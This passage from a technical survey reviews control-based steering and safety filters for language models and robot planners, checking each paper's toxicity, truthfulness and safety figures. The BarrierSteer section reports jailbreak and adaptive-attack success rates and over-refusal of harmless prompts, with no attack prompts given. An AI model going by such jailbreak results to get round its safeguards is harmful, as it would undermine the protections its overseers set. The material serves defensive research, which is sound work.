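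Suppose c = 0.5, ε = 0.05, L = 0.1 and the initial error is 1. After one layer the bound is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.60. It then falls to 0.37 and 0.24 over the next two layers and levels off at about 0.10. With c = 0.95, the bound would be 1.05 after one layer and would keep growing from layer to layer. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the controller shrinks errors quickly enough to outweigh the residual and the curvature.

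Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constants for real models by running sample prompts, calculating the curvature that each one implied at each layer, and keeping the largest value for each layer. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed below the resulting bound at every layer. Another prompt could still produce a larger curvature, so the bound is an estimate rather than a guarantee. It became looser for Japanese and adversarial prompts, although the measured tracking stayed stable.

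The proof also assumes a stronger controller than the one used to steer the text. It requires a correction based on the hidden state's whole deviation from the average path, but the steering rule responds only to the part along v. Deviations in other directions are not corrected directly, and later layers can turn them into errors in the reading v·z. Even if the steering rule met this requirement, the bound would cover only the hidden states and, through a corollary, the reading, not how often the model writes something toxic.

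### Results on toxicity

Skifstad and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 70 billion weights. As in the PID study, the models continued 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier of the same kind labelled the results. They repeated this five times. The table gives the figures without steering and with Activation-LQR. The perplexity figures are for the new text, measured with Mistral-7B, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

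| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Reduction factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 / 0.04 | 110 | 8.89 / 11.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 0.18 | 23 | 8.95 / 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 / 0.12 | 28 | 8.96 / 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 0.12 | 43 | 6.74 / 8.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 / 0.14 | 30 | 8.32 / 9.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 / 0.12 | 27 | 8.30 / 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 / 0.22 | 17 | 8.61 / 8.83 |
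| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 / 1.12 | 5 | 7.65 / 7.89 |

These are large reductions, and none of the seven rival methods brought toxicity on Llama-3-8B below 0.56 per cent. But the paper describes the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold across all models, when only three of the eight models in the table reached 30-fold. The two largest models had the smallest reductions, although limited computing power restricted the tests on them, so their settings may not have been the best available.

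The factors are also imprecise because so few toxic texts remained. On Llama-3-8B, six of 5,000 texts (0.12 per cent) were toxic, and three more would have lowered the factor from 43 to 29.

Perplexity rose on every model, by 37 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and by almost 150 per cent on Qwen-2.5-3B. Skifstad and colleagues could not explain the Qwen result. Some increase may be harmless, because a polite continuation of an abusive opening is less predictable than an abusive one. The proportion of distinct word pairs stayed close to its original value, which suggests that the models did not start repeating themselves. MMLU scores changed by at most 1.3 points on the seven models with up to 32 billion weights.

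Steering vectors built from RealToxicityPrompts also worked on prompts from a different source, a set of online comments, where toxicity fell from 7.18 to 0.24 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 3.44 per cent to zero for Gemma-2-9B. The method's success is therefore less likely to depend on peculiarities of one set of prompts, though it may still depend on peculiarities of the classifier.

Activation-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 tokens per second without steering to 34, while adding a fixed vector had no measurable effect on speed. The controller's stored gains took up 2 gigabytes of memory, on top of the 9.6 the model needed.

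### Truthfulness and general knowledge

Steering had different drawbacks when Skifstad and colleagues used it to make models answer more truthfully. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model cannot score well by giving noncommittal answers. They used language models trained for the purpose to assess whether answers were true and informative.

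On Qwen-2.5-32B, the score rose from 55 to 85, while MMLU fell from 83 to 75. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the score rose from 53 to 76 and MMLU fell from 79 to 72. On Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 46 to 64, but MMLU stayed at about 65.

The steering vectors probably capture something narrower than general truthfulness, such as a tendency to reject popular beliefs, which helps on TruthfulQA and can hurt elsewhere. A model that had become more truthful overall should not lose seven or eight points on an exam of factual knowledge. The researchers built the vectors by pairing questions from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with true and false answers, then tested the models on the open-ended version. Both versions draw on the same questions, which makes a narrow effect more likely and means the vectors may also contain information about the test.

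Methods other than feedback control can also improve this score. *ODESteer* (Zhao, 2026) treats steering as a differential equation and reports a 5.7 per cent improvement on TruthfulQA over earlier steering methods. When Skifstad and colleagues ran this method on Qwen-2.5-14B, it scored 71.6 on truthfulness, 4.7 points below Activation-LQR, but its MMLU score stayed at 78. A user who also needs the model to answer ordinary factual questions might reasonably prefer ODESteer.

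### Does the feedback help?

Skifstad and colleagues argue that PID Steering is effectively open-loop control. Researchers use the integral and derivative terms to calculate vectors in advance, then apply the same corrections to every text.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their design as closed-loop, with some justification. In the sequential version, each vector depends on the average error that remains after the earlier corrections, measured by running the steered prompts through the model. If a correction is too weak at one layer, the next layers make up for it. This feedback acts on the average of the training prompts while the vectors are being calculated, but during use the method cannot respond to a text that differs from that average.

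To test the value of live feedback, Skifstad and colleagues built a second PID controller that measures v·z for each new token and tracks the same setpoints as Activation-LQR. The table compares this controller with the offline version. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic texts, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Offline PID | Live PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (192) |
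| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (376) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.20 (8.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) |

Live feedback was clearly better than the offline controller on the two largest of these models. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the offline controller did not reduce toxicity. The two versions were about equal on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On the remaining two models, live feedback made the text so unpredictable that the toxicity figures mean little.

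The truthfulness results favour live feedback more consistently. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the offline version raised the score from 41 to 45, while the live version raised it to 60. But part of the comparison is unreliable because the published table gives identical offline PID figures for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, probably because of a copying error.

Feedback is not the only difference between the two controllers, since the live one also has a setpoint that the researchers can raise until toxicity is low enough. A strong fixed vector can also reduce toxicity a great deal. On Qwen-2.5-14B, simple vector addition cut it to 0.16 per cent but lowered the MMLU score from 79 to 61. Activation-LQR, which uses feedback, cut toxicity to 0.12 per cent with much less damage.

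LQR seems to improve live feedback as well, mainly when the user demands a large change. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B with highly toxic openings, 40 per cent of the unsteered texts were toxic. At λ = 1, live PID reduced this to 2.7 per cent and Activation-LQR to only 13.2 per cent. At λ = 2, live PID produced incoherent text, with just 19 per cent of word pairs distinct, down from 69 per cent without steering. Activation-LQR could be raised to λ = 2.5, where it reached 1.3 per cent toxicity with 55 per cent distinct pairs. Live PID at λ = 1 had almost the same diversity but twice the toxicity.

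The most direct test of feedback comes from *diffusion* language models, which refine a whole text over repeated steps. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) measured how far steering could shift a model's answers in a chosen direction. A controller that adjusted the steering strength in response to the emerging answer raised the measure from 1.8 to 16.7. Applying the same vectors in the same places, but at a constant strength equal to the controller's average, raised it to only 3.5. The constant strength was too weak for some questions and too strong for others, and it left 20.8 per cent of answers in an unusable format, against 7.8 per cent with feedback.

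A version of PID Steering that adapted from layer to layer but did not measure the output reached 3.1. In this experiment, the benefit came from measuring the output while the model was producing it, and adjusting the correction across layers was not enough. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in robots. Constant steering made a robot arm move higher but often made it fail the task, while a controller with feedback kept the arm high and still completed the task.

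## Benchmark tests of filters that act before a violation

Most of the steering methods in the previous section adjust every token, even when the text is already harmless. A safety filter intervenes only when the output would otherwise break a constraint. For generated text, the filter has to predict this from an unfinished reply, because by the time a classifier can recognise an insult, the model has already written it.

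Such a filter can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. False alarms matter a lot because most replies are harmless and a needless correction can make a good answer worse or turn it into a refusal.

### Predicting the final score

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control, an early method of this family. It relies on a value function, which estimates from the present state how well a process will end. For an unfinished reply, the value is the average score of the finished reply over all the ways the model might continue. It obeys the Bellman equation:

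V(now) = average of V(after the next token),

and when the reply is complete, V is simply its score. If the model has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a state worth 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance of reaching one worth −0.6, the present value is 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.6.

Kong and colleagues had each language model write one reply to every training prompt in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 prompts, each with two replies, one marked as better. A reward model trained on these preferences scored the replies. A small network then learned to predict the score from the language model's last hidden state at each token. During generation, RE-Control finds the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and moves the hidden state slightly that way. It takes 30 such steps before each token for Vicuna-7B and 200 for Falcon-7B.

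RE-Control makes a prediction but has no threshold for acting on it, so it corrects every token. It therefore has no false-alarm rate, and only the small size of its corrections protects text that was already good.

GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the dataset's preferred replies on 300 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 judged the model's reply better, followed by the computing time in hours. Controlled decoding, the strongest competing method, scores candidate tokens as the model generates a reply.

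| Method | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 57.6 / 0.60 | 42.3 / 0.67 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 66.0 / 0.69 | 52.3 / 0.59 |
| Fixed steering vector | 64.3 / 0.65 | 52.6 / 0.56 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6 / 32.13 | 49.6 / 48.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 / 0.85 | 58.0 / 1.93 |
| RE-Control and instruction | 80.3 / 0.93 | 62.6 / 2.00 |

On Vicuna, RE-Control led controlled decoding by three prompts out of 300, but it was 38 times faster. It led a fixed vector by 11 points on Vicuna and 5 on Falcon, which is further evidence for letting the correction depend on the text.

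As the steps grew larger, the reward rose at first and then fell, and the coherence and diversity of the text dropped to nearly zero. The small network was trained only on hidden states that the model reaches without intervention, so there is little reason to trust its predictions far from those states. It also predicts what happens if there are no further interventions, although RE-Control intervenes at every token. Kong and colleagues deal with these problems by keeping the steps small and choosing their size on 1,000 separate prompts.

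RE-Control combined with a prompt instruction had the highest win rate on both models when tested on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions from outside the training data. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes a successor that consistently did better than RE-Control. The successor still needs carefully tuned step sizes and has been tested only on single-turn prompts.

### Limiting how fast a score can fall

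CBF-LLM, the token filter by Miyaoka and Inoue, uses a step-by-step form of the barrier condition:

h(text with the new token) ≥ γ·h(text so far),

where h is a score that is positive for acceptable text and γ is a number from 0 to 1. In their experiment the goal was positive text. A sentiment classifier supplied h, the probability of "positive" minus the larger of the probabilities of "neutral" and "negative".

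The filter goes through the possible tokens, starting with the most probable. It adds each one to the text, scores the result and keeps the token if the condition holds. Once it has 30 acceptable tokens, it sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The next token is then sampled from these 30.

Suppose the text so far is "The new café is", its score is 0.4, and γ is 0.7. The next score must then be at least 0.28. The scores and probabilities below are invented, and the example has only four tokens.

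| Next token | Probability | New score | Allowed? | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.57 |
| small | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.43 |
| noisy | 0.2 | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| filthy | 0.1 | −0.5 | No | 0 |

The filter rejects "noisy" because the score would fall too fast, even though it would stay positive. A blacklist that rejects only negative scores, which is the same rule with γ = 0, would allow it. If the model draws "small", the next score must be at least 0.21. The lowest permitted score can shrink by 30 per cent with each token, so after five tokens it could be 0.07, but it never drops below zero. Rejecting "noisy" also rules out "noisy, but the coffee is worth it", which most people would call positive.

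Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They generated 100 texts of up to 30 tokens, all from the opening "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blacklist rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per text, while the barrier filter rejected 138 with γ = 0.2 and 162 with γ = 0.7. The barrier filter rejected fewer despite its stricter rule, probably because the blacklist allowed the score to fall close to zero, where many continuations would have made it negative. These counts do not show how many of the rejected tokens would have led to acceptable text.

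The filter needs a lot of computation for its size. The classifier runs more than 1,000 times for one short text, because it evaluates 30 approved tokens at each of 30 steps, plus the rejected ones.

Miyaoka and Inoue write that the condition "guarantees" acceptable text, but the guarantee covers only the text's score, not its meaning. It holds even when the model draws tokens at random, because the filter removes every token that fails, but it requires an acceptable opening and enough suitable tokens. They report that all the filtered texts were positive, yet one text that passed the blacklist contained the phrase "your work is too tiny". They also acknowledge that the classifier learned from complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

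*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) makes the filter less cautious by letting it look several tokens ahead. The model writes multiple continuations, and the filter checks the score only at the end of each. A sentence such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" can then pass even if its score is negative halfway through. *RBCBF* instead treats a violation as risk that builds up along the text, and it goes back to an earlier point to rewrite the rest under barrier control.

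### Finding the states that lead to offensive text

An aircraft flying towards a mountain can no longer avoid a crash once it is too close to turn away. In control engineering, such states form the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which a system will enter a failure set within a given time, whatever the controller does. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to the hidden states of LLMs.

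They define a margin as 0.5 minus the probability that a classifier assigns to "offensive". The value of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the reply:

V(now) = the smaller of the margin now and V(after the next token).

Suppose the margins after four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Calculated backwards from the end, the values are 0.1 for the last token and −0.2 for the three before it. A perfect predictor would raise the alarm at the first token, two tokens before the classifier reacts. Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler predictor that predicts only the final margin. It would give 0.1 throughout and raise no alarm, because the reply ends acceptably.

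The training data for the predictors came from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, which replied to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of potentially harmful questions. For every token, the data included the hidden state at layer 20 and the margin of the text up to that token. During use, the filter leaves the hidden state unchanged while the predicted value V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it tries random changes of limited size and applies the one with the highest V.

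On Llama-2-7B, the tube predictor flagged 98 per cent of the replies that turned out offensive, but also 25 per cent of those that stayed harmless. The final-margin predictor flagged 96 and 16 per cent respectively. About 14 per cent of the model's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts are offensive. In 1,000 such replies, the tube predictor would correctly flag about 139 and wrongly flag about 215, which means about three in five of its alarms would be false.

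The rival methods did worse. SaP, which encloses the safe hidden states within flat boundaries, flagged almost every reply, and RE-Control flagged none of the offensive ones. RE-Control's result is odd because its value function and the final-margin predictor both predict essentially the same thing, the score at the end. The training procedure is therefore a more likely cause than the idea behind RE-Control, and the result is only weak evidence against that idea.

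Karnik and Bansal report that the tube predictor gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. Their table shows where in the reply the alarm came (between the 7th and 12th tokens on average, depending on the model), but not where the offensive words began.

### Steering away from offensive text

The next table shows how often each method produced an inoffensive reply to prompts that had drawn an offensive one. The last column gives the share of offensive replies over all prompts, without steering and with the tube predictor.

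| Model | SaP (%) | RE-Control (%) | Tube predictor (%) | Offensive, all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12 | 33 | 85 | 8.0 / 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 48 | 73 | 9.9 / 4.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 22 | 38 | 69 | 7.5 / 3.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 30 | 17 | 54 | 3.9 / 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 40 | 67 | 1.9 / 1.7 |

The last column is less impressive than the others. On gpt-oss-20b, repairing two-thirds of the offensive replies should have left about 0.6 per cent of all replies offensive, but the measured share was 1.7 per cent. SaP and RE-Control each appear to have repaired 40 per cent of the offensive replies on this model, yet the overall share rose slightly under both. Perhaps some of the repaired replies would have come out inoffensive on any second attempt, or the filters made some harmless replies offensive. The overall figures are rough because they come from a single training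 run, but they are closer to what a user would experience.

Steering took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds per reply, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 for SaP and 3.0 to 11.7 for RE-Control. The steered replies were less related to their prompts, especially on Ministral. In one published example, Llama-2 generates a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm" in place of a disturbing passage. Coherence fell only slightly over the full set of prompts, where most replies need no correction.

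Karnik and Bansal trained their predictors only on BeaverTails but also tested them on RealToxicityPrompts and on UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The predictors did much better than the rival methods on both. However, the classifier that supplied the training margins was also used to label the steered replies as offensive or not, so the tests cannot detect offensive text that it misses.

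### "Inevitable" harm and greedy decoding

The network learned what happens when the model continues without intervention, whereas the formal tube contains states from which no controller could prevent a harmful completion. Karnik and Bansal write that when V is zero or less, a harmful completion is "inevitable" and the model is "guaranteed" to produce one, but if that were literally true, steering could not prevent it.

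"Guaranteed" is too strong even as a statement about the uncontrolled model. The network makes mistakes, as the false alarms on Llama-2 show. It also receives only the latest token's hidden state at one layer, while the model's next word depends on stored information about all the earlier tokens.

The analysis also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of continuing politely and a 40 per cent chance of adding an insult. Under greedy decoding it always continues politely, so the correct value is positive and the filter does not intervene. If the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would add the insult 40 per cent of the time.

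RE-Control's average accounts for random draws, but it can hide rare events. If 99 replies in 100 would score 0.4 and one would score −0.5, the average is 0.39, which looks safe. To catch rare harm under random sampling, a filter would have to estimate the probability of a violation, which neither method does.

Karnik and Bansal can compensate for some errors by raising the threshold, which catches more violations that the network underestimates but also causes more needless corrections. For Qwen2-1.5B they intervened whenever the predicted value was 0.3 or less. For Llama-2 and Ministral they kept the threshold at zero.

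### Safety classifiers as barriers

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, which uses a network to classify the current hidden state as belonging to a safe or a harmful reply. The network's output serves as a barrier function b, which is positive for safe states. The researchers labelled whole replies as safe or unsafe and gave every token its reply's label. The network can therefore learn to recognise early tokens of replies that later become harmful, without anyone marking where the harm begins.

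While the model is writing, BarrierSteer checks b at layer 20. If b is negative, it treats the change in the hidden state since the previous token as a velocity and makes the smallest adjustment to it that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α·b.

With the default strength α = 0.01 and b = −1, the barrier value has to rise by at least 0.01 from one token to the next. If the latest token moved the barrier value from 0.5 to −1, the controller replaces that step with a move to about 0.51, which practically cancels its harmful part. But if the previous token was already at −1, a move to −0.99 satisfies the condition. For a barrier with a constant slope, more than a third of a violation can remain after 100 tokens.

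Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. They trained it on 320 kinds of harmful request from HarmBench, a standard collection, and tested it on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They also tested it against a tenth method that was not in the training data, an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. Each cell of the table gives the percentage without a defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer.

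| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 28 / 33 / 32 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 42 / 39 / 43 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 28 / 29 / 29 |

As in the tests by Croce and colleagues, the adaptive attack, which is aimed at the defended system, is more informative. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all the familiar attacks but only about a quarter of the adaptive ones that would otherwise have succeeded, and that result varied by 23 points between training runs. It gave considerable protection on the other three models. On Llama-2, reminding the model of its safety rules in the prompt worked equally well against the adaptive attack, but the model then refused 68 per cent of harmless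 prompts.

BarrierSteer caused few extra refusals at the default strength. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29 to 77 per cent and lowered the MMLU score from 56 to 38.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It largely did on three models, but on Qwen2-1.5B the score fell from 25 to 13 per cent. The score was also 13 per cent at a tenth of the default strength, and three of the other steering methods scored about the same, so the drop may be due to a difference in how the researchers ran the test.

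The correction has a closed-form solution, so it added 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B. SaP finds its correction by gradient descent, which took 191 milliseconds with 100 steps.

### Combining several barriers

An operator may want to prevent several kinds of harm at once. Tran and colleagues combine K separately trained barriers into one:

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κ·b₁) + … + e^(−κ·b_K)),

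where κ sets how closely B follows the smallest barrier. With κ = 10 and two barriers at 0.2 and 0.5, B is 0.195. It can never exceed the smallest barrier, so keeping B positive keeps all of them positive.

The formula can also cause false alarms. If 14 barriers all equal 0.2 and κ is 10, B is −0.06, so the controller intervenes even though every barrier is satisfied. With κ = 100, B would be 0.17.

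Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts. Without steering, 22.8 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's replies to the test prompts were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 per cent. When linear probes replaced the networks, 2.9 per cent of replies were harmful. The researchers also tried using the barrier only to trigger a fixed steering vector. This worked much less well, so the benefit comes from the correction as well as the detection.

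Their theorem states that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. It assumes that a straight-line step approximates the change in the hidden state from one token to the next, which may be inaccurate when the next word changes the subject. In an earlier abstract, *BarrierSteer*, they called for methods with "rigorous theoretical guarantees". In the later version, they say the guarantee depends on the barriers having captured the intended property, and that it covers hidden states but not the worst case for generated text.

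### Replacing an agent's risky action

Stopping is often a reasonable response to harmful text, but not for a system that is steering a car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built ReGuard, a filter for agents, which are language models that take actions. ReGuard replaces a risky action with a safer one.

For each possible action, ReGuard learns a value that measures how close the system will come to failure if ReGuard acts as safely as it can from then on. Unlike Karnik and Bansal's predictor, which assumed that nobody would intervene, ReGuard accounts for its own interventions, so it can wait until the last point at which intervening would still work.

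Suppose a shopper has a budget of $50 and a cart with items costing $30, $25, $15, $12 and $8, and the agent can remove only two before checkout. The agent proposes to remove the $8 item. This lowers the total, so a filter that checks one step ahead allows it. But even if the agent removes the $30 item next, the total will be $52. ReGuard, if it has learned the values correctly, blocks the action and removes a more expensive item.

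Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights by reinforcement learning in simulators. Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor for a driving task and 150 hours for a shopping task. In the driving task, the model reads a description of a car's surroundings and steers left, right or straight ahead to get past two obstacles. The table shows how ReGuard performed when it made every decision itself.

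| Controller | Reached the goal (%) | Crashed or left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of training, with exact positions | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Training with a language model as judge | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

The two GPT models had no special training for the task, and stronger models have since appeared, so the comparison mainly shows how much such training helped a very small model.

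ReGuard's errors were the reverse of those in Karnik and Bansal's tests. It rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which an ideal controller could have recovered, so it rarely intervened needlessly. But it missed 44 per cent of the actions after which its own attempt to recover the car would fail.

ReGuard, used as a filter for other agents, increased the share of successful drives for all three models that Pandya and colleagues tried, including models not used in its training. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash. The retrained LlamaGuard stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the lowest crash rate but no more successful drives than the agents alone, and a real car can't be paused like a simulation. Adding a recovery controller to LlamaGuard barely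 helped, because LlamaGuard usually detected danger too late for the car to recover.

In the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within the budget in seven of eight cases. The small Llama model without the extra training did so in five.

In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The share of successful drives rose from 45 to 64 per cent, or from 26 to 42 per cent when the driver responded only to urgent advice. ReGuard gave advice at 62 and 72 per cent of the time steps, respectively. Much of this advice may have been necessary, given how badly the driver did alone. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to find the safe action.

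Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. They suggest adding one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses new trial runs to bound how often a predictor will be wrong in similar situations. The bound would hold even if a learned filter's value function were wrong, but only in situations like those in the trials. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably reproduces the consequences of each action. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car and two fixed obstacles, but Pandya and colleagues consider building one an open problem for many of the tasks people want agents to do.

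## Experiments on diffusion generators and robot policies

Experiments on robot plans, music and robot arms can show whether a controller changed what it was meant to change, because a short program can detect a collision, measure how high a robot lifts a cup, or count the notes in a piece of music directly from the output. Most experiments on language models instead count violations with a classifier or a second model, because whether a text is toxic is a matter of judgement. The robot and music experiments still need a separate measure of whether the output remained useful.

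### Correcting a sample while it forms

Researchers build a diffusion generator by adding noise to examples and training a network to remove it. The trained network starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a clean sample remains. The sample may be an image, a piece of music or a planned path (a list of positions called waypoints). Each step revises the whole sample, so a controller can inspect and correct all of it many times before it is finished.

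One simple correction is to replace the sample with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, as Donti and colleagues did with actions. The result can depend on when the controller makes this projection.

Suppose each sample is a point in the plane and the training data form two clusters, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). At each step the network moves the sample halfway to the nearer cluster. The constraint requires the first coordinate to be at least 0.5, and the sample starts at (−0.4, 1).

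- If the controller projects only once, at the end, the sample first travels to the left-hand cluster at (−2, 0). Projection then moves it to (0.5, 0).
- If the controller projects at every step, the first step takes the sample to (−1.2, 0.5) and projection moves it to (0.5, 0.5). The right-hand cluster is now nearer. The next step leads to (1.25, 0.25), which needs no correction, and the sample ends at (2, 0).

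Both results satisfy the constraint, but only the second resembles the training data. The network's next step depends on where the sample is, so an early correction affects every later step.

*Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) uses repeated projection to make plans obey a machine's equations of motion. Its main theorem shows that the finished plans have the same distribution as the optimal trajectories for linear systems with Gaussian noise where the best controller is a linear feedback rule. The theorem does not cover errors in the equations of motion.

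### Barrier functions inside denoising

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, put a barrier function inside the denoising process. Let b be the margin at a waypoint, which is positive if the waypoint satisfies the constraint. A barrier function normally keeps a system inside the safe set, but a plan that starts as noise is usually outside it. The controller therefore has to bring the plan in before the steps run out. The basic version requires

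db/dt ≥ −ε·(b − γ),

where t is denoising time, ε sets the speed of recovery and γ is a small positive target.

If b starts at −1, the slowest recovery that this rule allows is

b = γ − (γ + 1)·e^(−εt).

If εt = 5 at the end of denoising, the final margin is at least 0.003 with γ = 0.01, but could still be −0.007 with γ = 0, because the plan then approaches the boundary without reaching it. The first version of the method, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), had no γ, and its proof showed only that an unsafe plan converges to the boundary. The margins measured in a maze were negative by less than a millionth, which the researchers attributed to computation errors or the gaps between steps.

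At each step, the controller makes the smallest change to the network's proposed move that satisfies the condition at every waypoint. The researchers tested it in simulation on paths through a maze, two walking robots that had to stay below a roof, and a robot arm with limits on its joints. Each pair in the table gives the result without control, then the result with the basic controller. The margins are the worst recorded under a simple constraint and a more complex one. Higher scores mean better task performance.

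| Task | Worst margin, simple | Worst margin, complex | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.983 / 0.010 | −0.894 / 0.010 | 1.598 / 1.519 |
| Walker | −9.375 / 0.000 | −4.891 / 0.010 | 0.346 / 0.312 |
| Hopper | −2.180 / 0.000 | −1.862 / 0.010 | 0.455 / 0.430 |
| Robot arm | −0.057 / 0.072 | −0.065 / 0.069 | 0.650 / 0.925 |

A worst margin of zero or more means that no waypoint broke the constraint, so the violation rate with control was zero in these tests. The rate without control is unknown, because a single bad plan is enough to make the worst margin negative. The maze comparison also favours the controller, since the researchers chose constraints that the training data did not satisfy and the uncontrolled generator had no information about them.

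With the constraints enforced, scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent on the first three tasks, well within the variation between runs, and rose for the robot arm, perhaps because respecting the joint limits prevented collisions. Classifier guidance, which nudges the sample along the gradient of the constraint, did much worse in the maze. It still violated both constraints, and the score dropped to 0.384. Clipping the plan to the permitted region worked almost perfectly for the simple constraint but not for the complex one.

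In the maze, control raised the computing time per step from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds with a general-purpose solver, and to 0.007 seconds with a closed-form version.

### Plans that satisfy the constraint and still fail

In the maze, waypoints also got stuck at the edges of obstacles, a problem that the margins do not reflect. Once a waypoint is in the safe set, the basic controller never lets it leave, even if it would have to pass through an obstacle to join the rest of the path. The waypoint stays at the obstacle's edge, far from the one before it, which Xiao and colleagues call a local trap. A robot moving in a straight line between the two waypoints might hit the obstacle, although both waypoints are outside it.

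Every maze plan from the basic controller had at least two trapped waypoints. A relaxed version loosens the constraint early in denoising and enforces it fully towards the end. With this version, 46 per cent of plans had a trapped waypoint and 17 per cent had two or more. Applying the relaxed controller only during the last ten steps reduced these figures to 39 and 8 per cent. Early correction can therefore prevent the generator from finding a better plan, although it helped in the example with two clusters.

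SafeDiffuser passes the three-part test if the performance criterion is a non-negative margin at every waypoint. The uncertainty set contains all starting plans whose violations are not too large for the chosen γ, and the proof holds whatever moves the network proposes. However, the proof treats denoising as continuous, and it does not cover the stretches between waypoints or how closely the robot follows the plan. In the maze tests, one rival method met both constraints but scored about zero because its plans failed when the simulated robot tried to carry them out.

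In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) account for the robot's dynamics by combining barrier functions with model predictive control, which refines the plan at every denoising step. If the controller received only the finished plan, a poor plan could prevent it from finding any safe solution. They tested the method on a Franka robot arm in four simulated scenes, three with moving obstacles, and on a physical arm. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods.

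When several robots share a space, the plan must meet more constraints, since ten robots form 45 pairs that could collide. *MA-SafeDiffuser*, by Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, extends the barrier method to multiple robots by requiring the joint plan to lie in every safe set. *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, by Liang, Christopher and colleagues, uses projection instead.

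### Rules in generated music

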